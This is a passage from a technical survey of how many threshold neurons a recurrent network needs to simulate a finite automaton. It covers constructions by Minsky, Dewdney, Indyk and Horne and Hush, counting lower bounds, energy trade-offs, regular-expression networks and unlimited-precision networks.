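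Dhayalkar's network needs only n neurons instead of mn, because each symbol selects its own weight matrix, as in Omlin and Giles's second-order networks. Every layer reuses the same matrices, so the network is a recurrent network unrolled in time. Dhayalkar presents it as the first exact simulation of nondeterministic automata by feedforward networks, but Ameloot and Van den Bussche had already simulated these automata with recurrent networks in 2015, and they cite similar simulations from the 1990s.

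### A two-letter alphabet

Many size bounds assume that the automaton reads a binary alphabet, including Horne and Hush's bound and a 1995 lower bound by Indyk, which Cotterell, Svete and colleagues review in *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2024). This assumption obscures how network size depends on the size of the alphabet. Indyk's construction, which matches his lower bound, uses O(√n) neurons for an n-state automaton with two symbols, but O(m√n) for one with m symbols.

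To satisfy the assumption, one can write each symbol as a code of log₂ m bits, rounded up, and feed the network one bit at a time. The automaton then needs extra states to remember the part of the code read so far. If m is a power of 2, each original state becomes the root of a tree with up to m − 1 states. For bytes, with 256 possible values, the converted automaton has up to 255n states and takes eight steps per symbol instead of one. Minsky's network would grow from 256n neurons to 510n. Indyk's construction would need fewer neurons after the conversion, √(255n) or about 16√n instead of 256√n, ignoring constant factors.

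One can also supply all the bits of a code at once, on separate input lines, so that the network still runs in real time. This shortens the input vector, but Minsky's layout still needs a neuron for each pair of state and symbol. Reducing the number of neurons requires a further assumption.

### Separability

Svete and Cotterell call a deterministic automaton log|Σ|-separable, where |Σ| = m is the number of symbols, if at most one symbol leads from any state to any other and at most one leads from a state back to itself. The parity automaton has this property, and so do n-gram models, which predict each symbol from the last few, because the newest symbol in the new state is always the one just read. An automaton that checks whether a string contains a 1 doesn't have it, because after the first 1 both symbols keep it in the accepting state.

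In a separable automaton, the current state and a candidate next state together determine which symbol must arrive. The network can therefore compare two codes instead of keeping a neuron for every symbol. Let each code consist of the symbol's bits followed by their opposites. For four symbols the codes are:

| Symbol | Code |
|---|---|
| a | 0011 |
| b | 0110 |
| c | 1001 |
| d | 1100 |

Two of these codes share two 1s only if they are identical. Each candidate state has a block of four neurons. The current state sends the block the code of the symbol that leads to that candidate, the input sends the code of the symbol that has arrived, and each neuron computes the AND of its two bits. In a second update, one more neuron per state fires if two neurons in its block are on. For m symbols, this takes 2⌈log₂ m⌉ + 1 neurons per state. With 1,000 symbols, that is 21 neurons per state, compared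 with 1,000 in Minsky's network.

The comparison fails if two symbols, say b and c, lead to the same state. The block must accept either code, so the current state has to send their OR, 1111. But 1111 also matches a and d, so the network would wrongly enter the state on those symbols too.

Svete and Cotterell make any deterministic automaton separable by splitting each state into one copy per symbol, as Minsky's layout already does, and adding a new initial state. This gives mn + 1 states. If every state of the split automaton had its own block of neurons, the network would be larger than Minsky's. Splitting is worthwhile with Indyk's construction, where it gives O(log m · √(mn)) neurons instead of O(m√n). Ignoring constants, this is fewer neurons when the alphabet has more than 16 symbols.

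They also argue that for some automata the number of neurons must grow in proportion to the size of the alphabet. Their example has three states regardless of the alphabet's size. From state 0, the first symbol leads to state 1 and every other symbol leads to state 2. A block for state 2 would have to match the codes of all symbols but the first, and in a large alphabet the OR of those codes is all 1s, which matches the first symbol too.

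They state the result for all simple recurrent networks with threshold units, but their argument is only a sketch and covers only networks that recognize symbols by matching codes in this way. With one-hot inputs, three neurons are enough for their example. One is on at the start and then switches off. Another fires if the start neuron was on and the first symbol arrives, and the third fires if the start neuron was on and any other symbol arrives.

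The same idea works for every deterministic automaton. The network has one neuron for each pair of old and new states, which fires when the automaton was in the old state and the current symbol leads to the new one. This is still an AND of two signals, with weights of 0 and 1 and a bias of −1. If nothing leads back to the initial state, one extra neuron encodes the start. The network has at most n² + 1 neurons for any alphabet, because more symbols add columns of weights to the input matrix V instead of neurons.

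### A minimal number of states

The translation works even if the automaton is not as small as possible. Lower bounds on network size do require a smallest automaton, because any automaton can be padded with duplicate states that a network need not represent. A simple procedure minimizes a deterministic automaton in polynomial time. It deletes unreachable states, adds any missing transitions, and sorts the states into accepting and rejecting groups. Whenever some symbol takes two members of a group to different groups, it splits that group. When no more splits are possible, it merges each group into a single state. For a nondeterministic automaton, even finding the number of states in the smallest equivalent deterministic automaton is PSPACE-hard, as Baburin and Cotterell show.

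The smallest deterministic automaton does not always give the smallest network. The 20-state nondeterministic example has a minimal deterministic form with a million states, but the network built from the nondeterministic form has 40 neurons. Minsky's layout and the separable form also split states that minimization would merge.

### Assumptions that restrict the task

When the task is to recognize strings, these assumptions affect only the number of neurons, weights or updates. Every regular language has an automaton that is deterministic, reads a symbol at every step and has as few states as possible, so a translation theorem proved for such automata covers all regular languages. Coding the symbols in bits changes the form of the input, but networks can still recognize every regular language.

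Determinism restricts the class of tasks when the automaton defines probabilities, because some probabilistic automata have no deterministic equivalent, as Svete and colleagues point out. Working in real time can also restrict the class, depending on the network's precision. Extra updates can give a network with unlimited precision the power of a Turing machine, but a network with finitely many hidden vectors remains a finite automaton however many extra updates it gets.

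Constructions for transformers often rely on stronger assumptions, for example that the automaton is solvable (its transitions break down into resets and modular counters) or that the language is star-free (its smallest automaton never counts modulo a number). Changing the alphabet or adding states or updates cannot give every regular language these properties, so theorems that assume them cover only some regular languages.

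## Constructions with fewer neurons than states

A network of k threshold units has 2ᵏ configurations, one for each state of an automaton with 2ᵏ states. Dhayalkar lists "exponential compression" among the benefits of binary threshold units. If k neurons were enough to simulate any such automaton, one with a million states and two symbols would need 20 neurons instead of Minsky's two million.

Such a short code is hard to update. Each of the 20 neurons would have to compute its next value from the 20 old bits and the new symbol in a single weighted sum, but most Boolean functions of 21 bits are not threshold functions. We can choose which state gets which code, but for most automata no choice works. Parity, for example, fails with a one-bit code. Short codes do work for a few automata, such as one that remembers the last k bits.

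The bounds below are for automata with m states and a two-symbol alphabet, the convention in most papers on the problem. Alon, Dewdney and Ott (1991), in *Efficient Simulation of Finite Automata by Neural Nets*, proved that some automata need on the order of (m log m)^(1/3) neurons. Ignoring constants, that is about 270 neurons for a million states. They also gave a construction with O(m^(3/4)) neurons, which Svete and Cotterell (2023), in *Efficiently Representing Finite-state Automata With Recurrent Neural Networks*, trace to a 1977 paper by Dewdney. Horne and Hush reduced the number to O(√m) in 1993, and Indyk reached the same bound in 1995 by refining Dewdney's method.

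### Predecessor tables

Dewdney and Indyk both start from the question of which old states lead to a given group of new states. Take an automaton that reads a binary number from left to right and keeps track of its remainder on division by 9. It has nine states. From state r it moves to 2r on reading 0 and to 2r + 1 on reading 1, both modulo 9. Arrange the states in a three-by-three grid, with the next state after a 0 beside each one:

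| | Column 0 | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 0 | 0 → 0 | 1 → 2 | 2 → 4 |
| Row 1 | 3 → 6 | 4 → 8 | 5 → 1 |
| Row 2 | 6 → 3 | 7 → 5 | 8 → 7 |

If nine states are arranged in a three-by-three grid, a network can store the current state with six neurons, one for each row and one for each column. At any time, only the two neurons for the current state's row and column are on. For m states, this code takes about 2√m neurons.

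After a 0, the neuron for row 0 must be on if the new state is 0, 1 or 2. The arrows show that this happens from states 0, 1 and 5. Marking their cells gives the predecessor table for row 0 on the symbol 0:

| | Column 0 | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Row 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network has to detect whether the current state is in a marked cell. A single neuron receives weight aᵢ from the active row and bⱼ from the active column, and it fires if aᵢ + bⱼ > θ. No weights work for this table, for the same reason that a single neuron cannot compute XOR. The marks at (0, 0) and (1, 2) require a₀ + b₀ > θ and a₁ + b₂ > θ, so these four weights must add up to more than 2θ. The empty cells at (0, 2) and (1, 0) require a₀ + b₂ ≤ θ and a₁ + b₀ ≤ θ, so the same four weights must add up to at most 2θ.

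The solution is to cover the marks in the tables with simpler patterns, detect each pattern separately, and combine the results with an OR. The number of neurons then depends mainly on how many patterns it takes to cover the marks.

### Covering the tables with lines

Dewdney's patterns are lines. A line is a set of marks that all lie in one row, all lie in one column, or never share a row or column with each other. Svete and Cotterell call the last type a transversal.

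One neuron can detect marks in a single row or column. For the two marks in row 0 above, the neuron has weight 2 from row 0 and weight 1 from each of columns 0 and 1, and fires if the sum exceeds 2. A second neuron detects the remaining mark, with weight 1 from row 1 and weight 1 from column 2, and fires if the sum exceeds 1. These two neurons and an OR detect every mark in the table. Detecting a transversal takes two neurons. Its marks can be placed on the diagonal by reordering the rows and columns, so one neuron can test for cells on or above the diagonal and the other for cells on or below it.

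A table with N² marks needs at most 2N lines. Suppose we repeatedly remove the largest transversal from the marks that remain. If the i-th transversal had more than 2N − i marks for every i up to N, the first N transversals would contain more marks than the table has. So for some i ≤ N, the i-th transversal has at most 2N − i marks. By König's theorem, the marks left just before its removal can be covered by at most 2N − i rows and columns in total. Together with the i − 1 transversals already removed, that makes fewer than 2N lines.

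With two symbols, the network needs at most about 16m^(3/4) detectors. On each symbol, every state leads to exactly one row, so the √m row tables share m marks, an average of √m each. The same is true of the column tables. A table with √m marks needs at most 2m^(1/4) lines, and an uneven distribution of marks only lowers the total. The two symbols require 4√m tables, and each line takes up to two neurons, which gives the bound. For a million states, it is roughly 500,000 detectors, a quarter of Minsky's 2m. The bound is lower than Minsky's only for automata with more than about 4,000 states.

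### Indyk's improvement

Indyk covers the tables with patterns that have at most one mark in each column. The table for row 0 is itself such a pattern, so it needs only one. Detecting it takes two neurons. Give row i the weight −i, and give each column the number of the row that contains its mark. The sums are:

| | Column 0 | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Row 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
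| Row 2 | −2 | −2 | −1 |

The sum is 0 exactly at the marks. One neuron fires if the sum exceeds −1/2, the other if it is below 1/2, and both fire only if it is 0. A column without a mark gets a weight so large that no row can cancel it. Svete and Cotterell call these patterns non-decreasing, because the marks never move up from left to right. Reordering the columns puts any pattern with at most one mark per column into this form.

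The number of patterns a table needs equals the number of marks in its fullest column. To limit this number, Indyk also changes the code. He writes the state's number with four digits in base r, where r is m^(1/4) rounded up, and uses one neuron for each value of each digit. A million states give r = 32, so 128 neurons store the state. Each update begins by combining pairs of digits into a row and a column, which takes about 2√m more neurons.

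Each value of each digit now has its own table, which makes about 4m^(1/4) tables per symbol. The tables for one digit contain m marks in total, so each has m^(3/4) on average, or m^(1/4) per column. If the marks are spread evenly, m^(1/4) patterns cover each table, and the total is 4√m patterns per symbol. For a million states and two symbols, this comes to about 16,000 detectors.

Whether the marks are spread evenly depends on how we number the states. Indyk proved that a suitable numbering always exists by showing that a random one works with positive probability. With rows and columns alone, a typical table would average one mark per column, and a random numbering would leave several marks in some columns. The four-digit code helps because it raises the average to m^(1/4), and the fullest column is then usually only a little above the average.

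Both networks need several updates for each symbol, as Svete and Cotterell note, to detect the patterns, combine the results, and select the candidate that matches the symbol. The number of updates doesn't depend on m, but the networks can't accept the next symbol until these updates are finished, whereas Minsky's network accepts a new symbol at every update.

### The transition rule as a Boolean function

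Horne and Hush keep the code as short as possible, at ⌈log₂ m⌉ bits for m states, and use extra neurons to compute the next code from the old one. Their automata output a bit at every step. For a million states, the transition rule therefore has 21 input bits (20 for the old state and one for the symbol) and 21 output bits (20 for the new state and one for the output). The rule is a Boolean function, so a feedforward circuit can compute it. Feeding the new state back into the input turns the circuit into a recurrent network.

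A fairly simple circuit already gets close to √m neurons. Split the 21 input bits into a group of 13 and a group of 8:

1. The first layer has a neuron for each of the 2¹³ = 8,192 values of the larger group. Exactly one of them fires.
2. The second layer has a neuron for each pair of an output bit and one of the 256 values of the smaller group, which makes 5,376 neurons. Such a neuron fires if the smaller group has its value and the truth table has a 1 for its output bit. The connection from the active first-layer neuron supplies this entry of the table.
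3. Each of the 21 output neurons fires if any of its 256 second-layer neurons fires.

The total is 13,589 neurons. For x inputs and y outputs, the best split gives about 2√(y·2ˣ) neurons. Here x and y are both ⌈log₂ m⌉ + 1, so the network has O(√(m log m)) neurons.

To remove the logarithm, Horne and Hush use a lemma that Lupanov published in 1973. It states that threshold circuits can compute any Boolean function with x inputs and y outputs using

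O(√(y·2ˣ / (x − log₂ y)))

neurons. When x and y are both about log₂ m, the factor y in the numerator and the denominator nearly cancel, which leaves O(√m). Horne and Hush cite the lemma without its proof, which they call extremely complex. Šíma, in *Energy Complexity of Recurrent Neural Networks*, reworks the construction in full and knew of no other complete account besides Lupanov's Russian original.

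In the simple circuit, each possible connection between the first two layers records one bit of the truth table by being present or absent. Lupanov's circuit uses larger whole-number weights, which record several bits each. It splits the input into three groups, u, v and z, where z has only a few bits. Fix an output bit. For any given u and v, its values for all possible z form a short word, and the circuit looks this word up in four layers:

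1. One neuron fires for the current value of v.
2. Every possible word has a pair of neurons. The weight from the active first-layer neuron tells the pair which value d of u produces that word. One neuron fires if u ≥ d and the other if u ≤ d, so both fire only if u = d.
3. The third layer picks out the bit of the word that belongs to the current z.
4. The output neurons collect these bits into the code of the new state.

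The second layer is the same equality test that Indyk uses. It works only if, for a given v, different values of u produce different words. Lupanov therefore writes the word as the XOR of two other words that have this property. The circuit looks up both, and the third layer compares them.

With Šíma's parameters, Lupanov's circuit needs about 27,000 neurons for an automaton with a million states, twice as many as the simple circuit. It is smaller than the simple circuit only for much larger automata.

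In either circuit, one step of the automaton requires several network layers. Horne and Hush count a pass through all the layers as a single time step. If each layer takes one time step, as in a simple recurrent network, the pass takes three or four.

Using fewer neurons also requires more connections. For an automaton with a million states and two symbols, Minsky's matrix U has four million 1s, while the simple circuit can have up to 44 million connections between its first two layers, one for each 1 in the truth table.

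### Restrictions on weights and connections

Large weights make little difference to the number of neurons needed. Horne and Hush show that O(√(m log m)) neurons are enough even if every weight and threshold is −1 or 1, using a decomposition much like the simple circuit above. This bound exceeds the one for unrestricted weights by a factor of √(log m), which they point out is only eight for an automaton with 18 × 10¹⁸ states.

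Limiting the number of inputs per neuron matters much more. A neuron in the second layer of the simple circuit can have more than 8,000 inputs. If each neuron may have only two inputs, Horne and Hush's construction needs O(m) neurons. The construction branches on the input bits in a tree and shares the parts that compute functions of the last few bits.

Alon and colleagues had similarly warned that the neurons in their own construction may be so complicated that each amounts to a network in itself. Under mild restrictions, which they consider almost necessary in practice, their upper and lower bounds on the number of neurons are both linear in m. The size of Minsky's network is therefore of the right order when neurons have to be simple.

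### Larger alphabets

In their review, Svete and Cotterell state Dewdney's and Indyk's theorems for any alphabet Σ, with bounds of O(|Σ|m^(3/4)) and O(|Σ|√m). The factor |Σ| comes from building separate tables for each symbol. It doesn't appear in the original two-symbol theorems, and Svete and Cotterell omit it from their abstract.

The number of neurons need not grow that fast with the alphabet. If each symbol is encoded in ⌈log₂ |Σ|⌉ bits, the transition rule has ⌈log₂ m⌉ + ⌈log₂ |Σ|⌉ inputs, and Lupanov's lemma gives O(√(|Σ|m)) neurons. If the input is one-hot, another ⌈log₂ |Σ|⌉ neurons can convert it to this code first, and the bound stays the same. This saves as many neurons as feeding in the code one bit at a time, without adding states to the automaton.

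### Active neurons and time per symbol

Šíma defines a network's energy as the largest number of neurons that fire at the same moment. This measure is motivated by biology, since a neuron uses much more energy when firing than when resting. According to Šíma, in *Energy-Time Tradeoff in Recurrent Neural Nets*, only about 1 percent of the brain's neurons can be substantially active at once.

Minsky's network scores very low on this measure, because only one of its state neurons fires at a time. Lupanov's circuit scores high, because at least one neuron in each pair in its second layer always fires, since u is always at least d or at most d. Roughly half of this large layer is therefore active on every input, even though only the few pairs with both neurons on matter for the result.

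Šíma reduces the energy by processing the second layer in blocks. A large threshold keeps all the layer's neurons off until a chain of control neurons releases them, one block at a time. When both neurons of a pair fire, their strong mutual connections keep them on after the block shuts down, while all other neurons in the block switch off. After the last block, the third layer reads the pairs that are still on, and a final control neuron resets the layer.

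The result is a trade-off between energy and time at a fixed order of network size. A network of s = Θ(√m) neurons can simulate any automaton with m states using energy O(e) and O(s/e) time steps per symbol, for any e between log s and s. With Šíma's parameters for a million states, if all the pairs for the current symbol form a single block, a symbol takes five steps and about 2,750 neurons fire at once. Using blocks of 100 pairs increases the time to 31 steps but reduces the number of neurons firing at once to fewer than 250.

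Šíma proves that for some automata, a network of s neurons that spends τ steps on each symbol needs energy of at least s^(c/τ), where c is a positive constant. The proof applies only when τ grows more slowly than roughly log s. When τ is constant, this lower bound is only some small power of s, well below the energy the construction uses, which is proportional to s.

### Networks built from regular expressions

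A regular expression describes a language by combining symbols through union (written +), concatenation, and repetition (written \*). *Neural Language Acceptors* (Šíma and Wiedermann, 1995) translates an expression of length n into a network of O(n) neurons without first building a deterministic automaton.

The network has one neuron for each 0 or 1 in the expression, plus a start neuron, an input neuron and an output neuron. One letter's neuron connects to another's if the second letter can directly follow the first in a string the expression describes. As in the network for nondeterministic automata, several neurons can be active at once, and the weight on the input ensures that a neuron fires only when its letter arrives and at least one of its predecessors was active. For a neuron with d predecessors, this weight is d if its letter is 1 and −d if its letter is 0.

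*Neuromata* (2016), a set of lecture notes, gives the example (1(0 + 0(1 + 0)))\*, which describes all strings made of the blocks 10, 101 and 100. The expression contains five letters, so the network has eight neurons. On the string 101 it goes through these steps:

1. The first 1 activates the neuron for the opening 1.
2. The 0 activates the neurons for both 0s that can follow it. One of them can end a block, so the network accepts 10.
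3. The second 1 activates the neuron for the inner 1, which completes the block 101. It also activates the opening 1 again, in case the block 10 has ended and a new one has begun. The network accepts because of the inner 1.

The length of an expression can be much smaller or much larger than the number of states. Some short expressions describe languages whose smallest deterministic automaton has exponentially many states. For other languages, even the shortest expression is much longer than the number of states, so O(√m) is the better bound.

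Šíma and Wiedermann also prove that the O(n) bound can't be improved in general. For every n, they give a language with an expression of length O(n) and consider 2ⁿ − 1 beginnings of its strings, each made of fewer than n blocks of the form 1 or 10. For any two of these beginnings, some continuation completes one to a string in the language but not the other. The network must therefore be in a different configuration after each beginning, which requires at least n binary neurons.

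Some expressions still need far fewer neurons. Šíma and Wiedermann recognize one fixed string of n bits with only O(√n) neurons. For a string of a million bits, a buffer of 1,000 neurons holds the latest 1,000 bits of input. Another 1,000 neurons each store one 1,000-bit piece of the string in their weights and compare it with the buffer, and 2,000 clock neurons trigger the right comparison every 1,000 steps. This network has O(n) connections with weights of constant size. A second version has only O(√n) connections, but its weights can be as large as 2^√n. Describing either network in full takes a number of bits proportional to n.

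## Counting proofs that most automata need many neurons

The most compact known construction simulates any m-state automaton with on the order of √m threshold units. A counting argument can show that much smaller networks are not enough for every such automaton, without examining the networks one by one. Each network recognizes only one language, so if m-state automata recognize more languages than there are networks with k neurons, some of these automata need more than k neurons. The neuron counts below are for a two-symbol alphabet.

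### How many automata there are

An automaton with m states has 2m entries in its transition table and m choices for each, so there are m^(2m) possible tables. Many of these describe the same language, for example when they differ only in how the states are numbered. A smaller family avoids this double counting. Its automata have states 0 to m − 1 arranged in a circle, and state 0 is both the initial state and the only accepting one. The symbol 0 moves the automaton one place around the circle, while the symbol 1 can take each state to any state. The family has m^m members because there are m choices for each of the m entries for the symbol 1.

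No two automata in the circular family accept the same language. Suppose two of them send state i to different states on a 1. After i zeros and a 1, they are in different states, and some number of further zeros brings one of them to state 0 but not the other. Horne and Hush use a count of (2m)^m for automata that also output a bit at each step. The circular family also gives this count if its automata output bits, because each transition on 1 can output either bit.

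A larger family would hardly improve the bounds. There are m! ways to number m states. Dividing m^(2m) by m! gives m^m times a factor that grows only exponentially in m, so identifying one automaton takes m log₂ m bits, plus at most a constant times m. For 1,024 states, the main term is 10,240 bits.

### How many networks there are

A threshold unit has infinitely many possible weights but can compute only finitely many functions. With two inputs it can compute 14 of the 16 Boolean functions, all except XOR and its opposite. With n inputs, the n weights and the threshold are the coordinates of a point in space. Each of the 2ⁿ input patterns defines a flat boundary between the points where the unit fires on that pattern and the points where it doesn't. Points on the same side of every boundary give the same function, so the number of functions is at most the number of regions the boundaries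 form. Horne and Hush cite a 1963 formula by Winder that gives at most 2vⁿ/n! functions for v input patterns. For v = 2ⁿ this is at most 2^(n²), so a unit with ten inputs can compute at most 2¹⁰⁰ of the 2¹⁰²⁴ Boolean functions. Šíma (2008), in *Computational Resources in Neural Network Models*, gives the actual number of functions as 2^Θ(n²).

In a simple recurrent network with k hidden units, each unit reads the k old values and the new bit, so it has at most 2^((k+1)²) possible functions. The hidden units, the output unit and the initial state together allow at most

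2^(k(k+1)² + k² + k)

different networks, or roughly 2^(k³). To cover the m^m automata in the circular family, k³ must be at least of order m log m, which gives k = Ω((m log m)^(1/3)). This is the bound that Alon and colleagues proved in 1991.

For 1,024 states, the exponent in the formula is 9,240 when k = 20 and 10,626 when k = 21. Since the family has 2^10,240 members, some members need at least 21 hidden units. The same bound covers layered networks and networks that take several updates per symbol. Allowing up to a million updates per symbol only multiplies the count by a million, which adds 20 to the exponent.

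### Restrictions that raise the bound

The exponent k³ is the product of k neurons and k² bits per neuron, where the bits measure how many functions a neuron can compute. A restriction on the network lowers the number of bits per neuron, so more neurons are necessary. Up to constant factors, the requirement is always

k × (bits per neuron) ≥ m log₂ m.

If each neuron has at most two inputs, specifying their sources takes about 2 log₂ k bits, and specifying which of the 14 functions the neuron computes takes four more. Then k log k must be at least of order m log m, so k = Ω(m).

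If every weight and threshold comes from a fixed set of w values, specifying a neuron takes at most about k log₂ w bits. For constant w, this gives k = Ω(√(m log m)). Alon and colleagues proved these two bounds for fully connected networks. Horne and Hush extended them to layered networks and found constructions that match both.

Weights may also grow with the network, as long as they are whole numbers no larger than some fixed power of k. Each weight then takes O(log k) bits, and each neuron takes O(k log k) bits. The requirement becomes k² log k ≥ m log m, up to constants. Since log k and log m differ only by a constant factor in the relevant range, k = Ω(√m).

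Horne and Hush also prove a √m bound that holds however large the weights are. It assumes that only ⌈log₂ m⌉ neurons carry the state from one symbol to the next, and that the rest of the network is a circuit with no memory between symbols. For 1,024 states, this circuit has eleven input bits (ten for the state and one for the symbol), and so only 2,048 possible inputs. A neuron in a late layer may read 30 other neurons, but together those 30 can form at most 2,048 different patterns. By Winder's formula, such a neuron can compute at most 2,048³⁰ = 2³³⁰ functions, compared with at most 2⁹⁰⁰ if its 30 inputs could form any pattern. In general, the assumption reduces the number of bits needed to specify each neuron's function from about k² to about k log m, which gives k = Ω(√m).

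A longer state code weakens this bound because it allows more patterns. If b neurons carry the state, each neuron has about bk bits, and the bound becomes √(m log₂ m / b). For 1,024 states, that is 32 neurons when b = 10 and about 22 when b = 22. When b = 22, every neuron carries part of the state, and the bound is the cube root again. Horne and Hush left open whether a sparser code, spread over more neurons, could make the whole network smaller. Indyk's sparser code uses about 4m^(1/4) neurons, but his whole network still has on the order of √m neurons.

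### The gap between m^(1/3) and √m

Indyk's √m lower bound needs bounded weights, though not every source states this condition. In *Energy Complexity of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Šíma calls networks of Θ(√m) neurons size-optimal without naming a condition, and credits the proof to Indyk and to Horne and Hush. Šíma and Wiedermann restrict Indyk's bound to networks whose weights are polynomial in the number of neurons, as do *Neuromata*, Šíma's *Analog Stable Simulation of Discrete Neural Networks* (1997) and his 2008 tutorial.

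Šíma gives a different condition for Horne and Hush's bound, that the network takes at most O(log m) updates per symbol, and cites their 1996 journal article. Their 1993 paper instead requires the number of "unit time delays" to be ⌈log₂ m⌉. These delays are the feedback connections that carry the state to the next symbol, so the condition limits the length of the state code. Šíma's time limit may come from a misreading of "unit time delays".

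A limit on time does give nearly the same bound, though, by a different count. Let N be a power of 2 and take automata that work in three stages:

1. The first log₂ N bits lead to one of N states, along the branches of a tree.
2. The next symbol leads from there to one of N other states, according to an arbitrary table.
3. Each of these N states stands for a number in binary. As the automaton reads further symbols, it accepts or rejects according to the successive bits of that number, which reveals the table entry.

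Such an automaton has fewer than 4N states, and there are Nᴺ possible tables. A set of N strings of length 2 log₂ N distinguishes all these automata. A network that takes p updates per symbol makes 2p log₂ N updates on each string. In any one update, a neuron receives at most N different patterns, one per string, and can respond to them in at most about N^(k+1) ways. Over all the updates, k neurons therefore allow about N^(2pk² log₂ N) behaviours. This number must be at least Nᴺ, so k must be at least of order √(m/(p log m)), whatever the weights and the state code.

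For networks with polynomial weights, the gap has closed, and √m is the right order. For networks with unlimited weights and a constant number of updates per symbol, it has closed up to a factor of √(log m). The gap remains wide only for networks with both very large weights and many updates per symbol, where the cube-root bound is still the best these counts give.

The table lists all the bounds for 1,024 states, ignoring constant factors:

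| Neurons | For m = 1,024 | What the number means |
|---|---|---|
| log₂ m | 10 | Minimum for giving each state its own code |
| (m log₂ m)^(1/3) | 22 | Lower bound for any network of threshold units |
| √m | 32 | Lower bound if the weights are polynomial or ⌈log₂ m⌉ neurons carry the state; constructions match it |
| √(m log₂ m) | 101 | Lower bound if the weights come from a fixed finite set; constructions match it |
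| m^(3/4) | 181 | Upper bound from Dewdney's construction, since improved to √m |
| m | 1,024 | Lower bound if each neuron has a constant number of inputs; constructions match it |

Constants matter at this size. With them, Dewdney's bound exceeds the 2,048 neurons in Minsky's network.

### Most automata, but no particular one

Almost all automata in the circular family need networks with more than 20 hidden units. The family contains 2^10,240 automata, and networks with 20 hidden units can implement at most 2^9,240 of them, or one in 2^1,000.

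But the proof doesn't identify any of them. Some automata with 1,024 states need few neurons. The one that remembers the last ten bits, for example, needs only ten. A computer could in principle find one that needs many by listing every network with 20 hidden units and picking the first automaton that none of them matches, but the list could have 2^9,240 entries.

The automata that people study usually have short descriptions, and counting gives only weak bounds for these. For example, "the remainder of a binary number on division by 1,021" specifies an automaton with 1,021 states in one line. Fewer than 2^(B+1) automata have descriptions of at most B bits, so the general count gives a lower bound of only about B^(1/3) neurons. For descriptions of 1,000 bits, this is about ten neurons, a bound that already follows from the 1,021 states in the example.

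Šíma and Wiedermann prove their lower bound for regular expressions using explicit hard languages. But their argument only counts the configurations that a network must reach, so it cannot show that an automaton with m states needs more than about log₂ m neurons.

A larger bound for a specific automaton would require a proof that threshold circuits need many neurons to compute its transition rule. Such proofs are scarce. According to Šíma's 2008 tutorial, complexity theorists had shown that three layers can do more than two when the size and weights are polynomial. Their example is a function that computes the AND of each matching pair of bits in two lists and outputs whether the number of 1s is odd. No such separation was known for more than three layers. No one had even ruled out that three-layer circuits with a linear number of gates could solve NP-complete problems. A rank argument does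 identify specific hard cases among automata that define probabilities.

### Neurons with unlimited precision

All these bounds on the number of neurons assume that a neuron outputs a single bit. They hold however large the weights are, because a threshold unit can compute only finitely many functions. According to Šíma's tutorial, a unit with n inputs needs weights of Θ(n log n) bits in the worst case. The bounds no longer hold if outputs can have unlimited precision, because one neuron can then store the whole transition table in the digits of a number.

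The usual code goes back to Siegelmann and Sontag in 1991. It writes numbers in base 4, with the digit 1 for a 0 and the digit 3 for a 1. Parity's table has four entries, for the pairs (even, 0), (even, 1), (odd, 0) and (odd, 1). They are even, odd, odd and even, or 0110. The digits 1331 then give the number

z = 1/4 + 3/16 + 3/64 + 1/256 = 125/256.

To read the table, the network uses the saturated-linear function σ, which leaves numbers between 0 and 1 unchanged, turns smaller ones into 0 and larger ones into 1. Two formulas extract the first bit and remove it:

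first bit = σ(4z − 2)

remainder = 4z − 2 × (first bit) − 1

The first formula gives 0 if the first digit is 1, because z is then below 1/2, and 1 if the digit is 3, because z is then at least 3/4. The entry for (odd, 0) is third, so the network removes two digits, turning 125/256 into 61/64 and then 13/16. The first bit of 13/16 is σ(5/4) = 1, so the next state is correctly "odd".

Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) explain in *Iterated Narrow Networks* why ordinary binary digits would not work. In binary, 0.0111… and 0.1 are the same number, so two different tables could share a code. Reading the first bit would also require a jump, which continuous functions such as σ can't make. The base-4 code leaves a gap between 1/2 and 3/4 in which σ can rise from 0 to 1.

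Two such numbers can store the tape of a Turing machine, one for the part to the left of its head and one for the rest. A universal Turing machine can simulate any other Turing machine from a description on its tape. A network that simulates a universal machine can therefore run any finite automaton without adding neurons, because only the number that encodes the tape changes. Šíma's tutorial lists two such networks. Siegelmann and Sontag's has 886 neurons and slows the computation by a constant factor, while Indyk's has 25 neurons but a slowdown that grows with the square of the input's length.

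Bournez and colleagues build a ReLU network with four neurons per layer and apply it repeatedly to its own output. One of its four numbers stores the left part of the tape, and another stores the machine's state together with the right part. A third is scratch space, and the fourth becomes and stays positive if the network ever reads an invalid digit. Without this check, three neurons per layer are enough. The network has many layers, so it has more than four neurons in total, but for a universal machine that total is fixed. It follows that no algorithm can decide in general whether repeatedly applying such a network will ever lead from one given region to another.

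*On the Computational Complexity and Formal Hierarchy of Second Order Recurrent Neural Networks* (Mali, Kifer and colleagues, 2023) gives a figure of 11 neurons for simulating any Turing machine, but this is a count per tape cell, and a long tape needs many times as many. The constructions in the paper's proofs index the neurons by tape position, connect each position to its neighbours, and keep the outputs close to 0 or 1. The number 11 matches a universal machine with six states and four symbols, plus one extra neuron.

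A network of fixed size needs more time and precision to simulate larger automata. The table of an automaton with 1,024 states has 2,048 entries of ten bits each. To look up an entry near the end, the network has to remove about 20,000 digits. It has to do something similar for every input symbol. The number that stores the table takes 40,960 bits. A 64-bit floating-point number has 53 significant bits, which is enough for the table of a four-state automaton but not a five-state one.

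Noise also removes the advantage. Šíma (2019) notes that saturated-linear networks with integer weights are equivalent to finite automata, and those with rational weights to Turing machines. According to his 2008 tutorial, noise in the neurons reduces even the more powerful networks to finite automata at most. Gaussian noise, the subject of Maass and Sontag's *Analog neural nets with Gaussian or other common noise distributions*, also prevents them from recognizing many regular languages. Šíma's tutorial indicates that they can then recognize only definite languages, in which a fixed number of final symbols decides whether a string belongs, so they cannot recognize parity.

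### The bound in bits

Even with unlimited precision, a network has to store the table somewhere. Suppose that one can write down every network in at most B bits, including its connections, weights, thresholds and initial state. There are fewer than 2^(B+1) such descriptions, and each of the m^m automata in the circular family needs its own. Therefore

B > m log₂ m − 1.

Some automaton with 1,024 states needs a network whose description is at least 10,240 bits long. This bound assumes that the activation function and the rule for decoding the description are the same for all automata, since otherwise they could contain the transition table.

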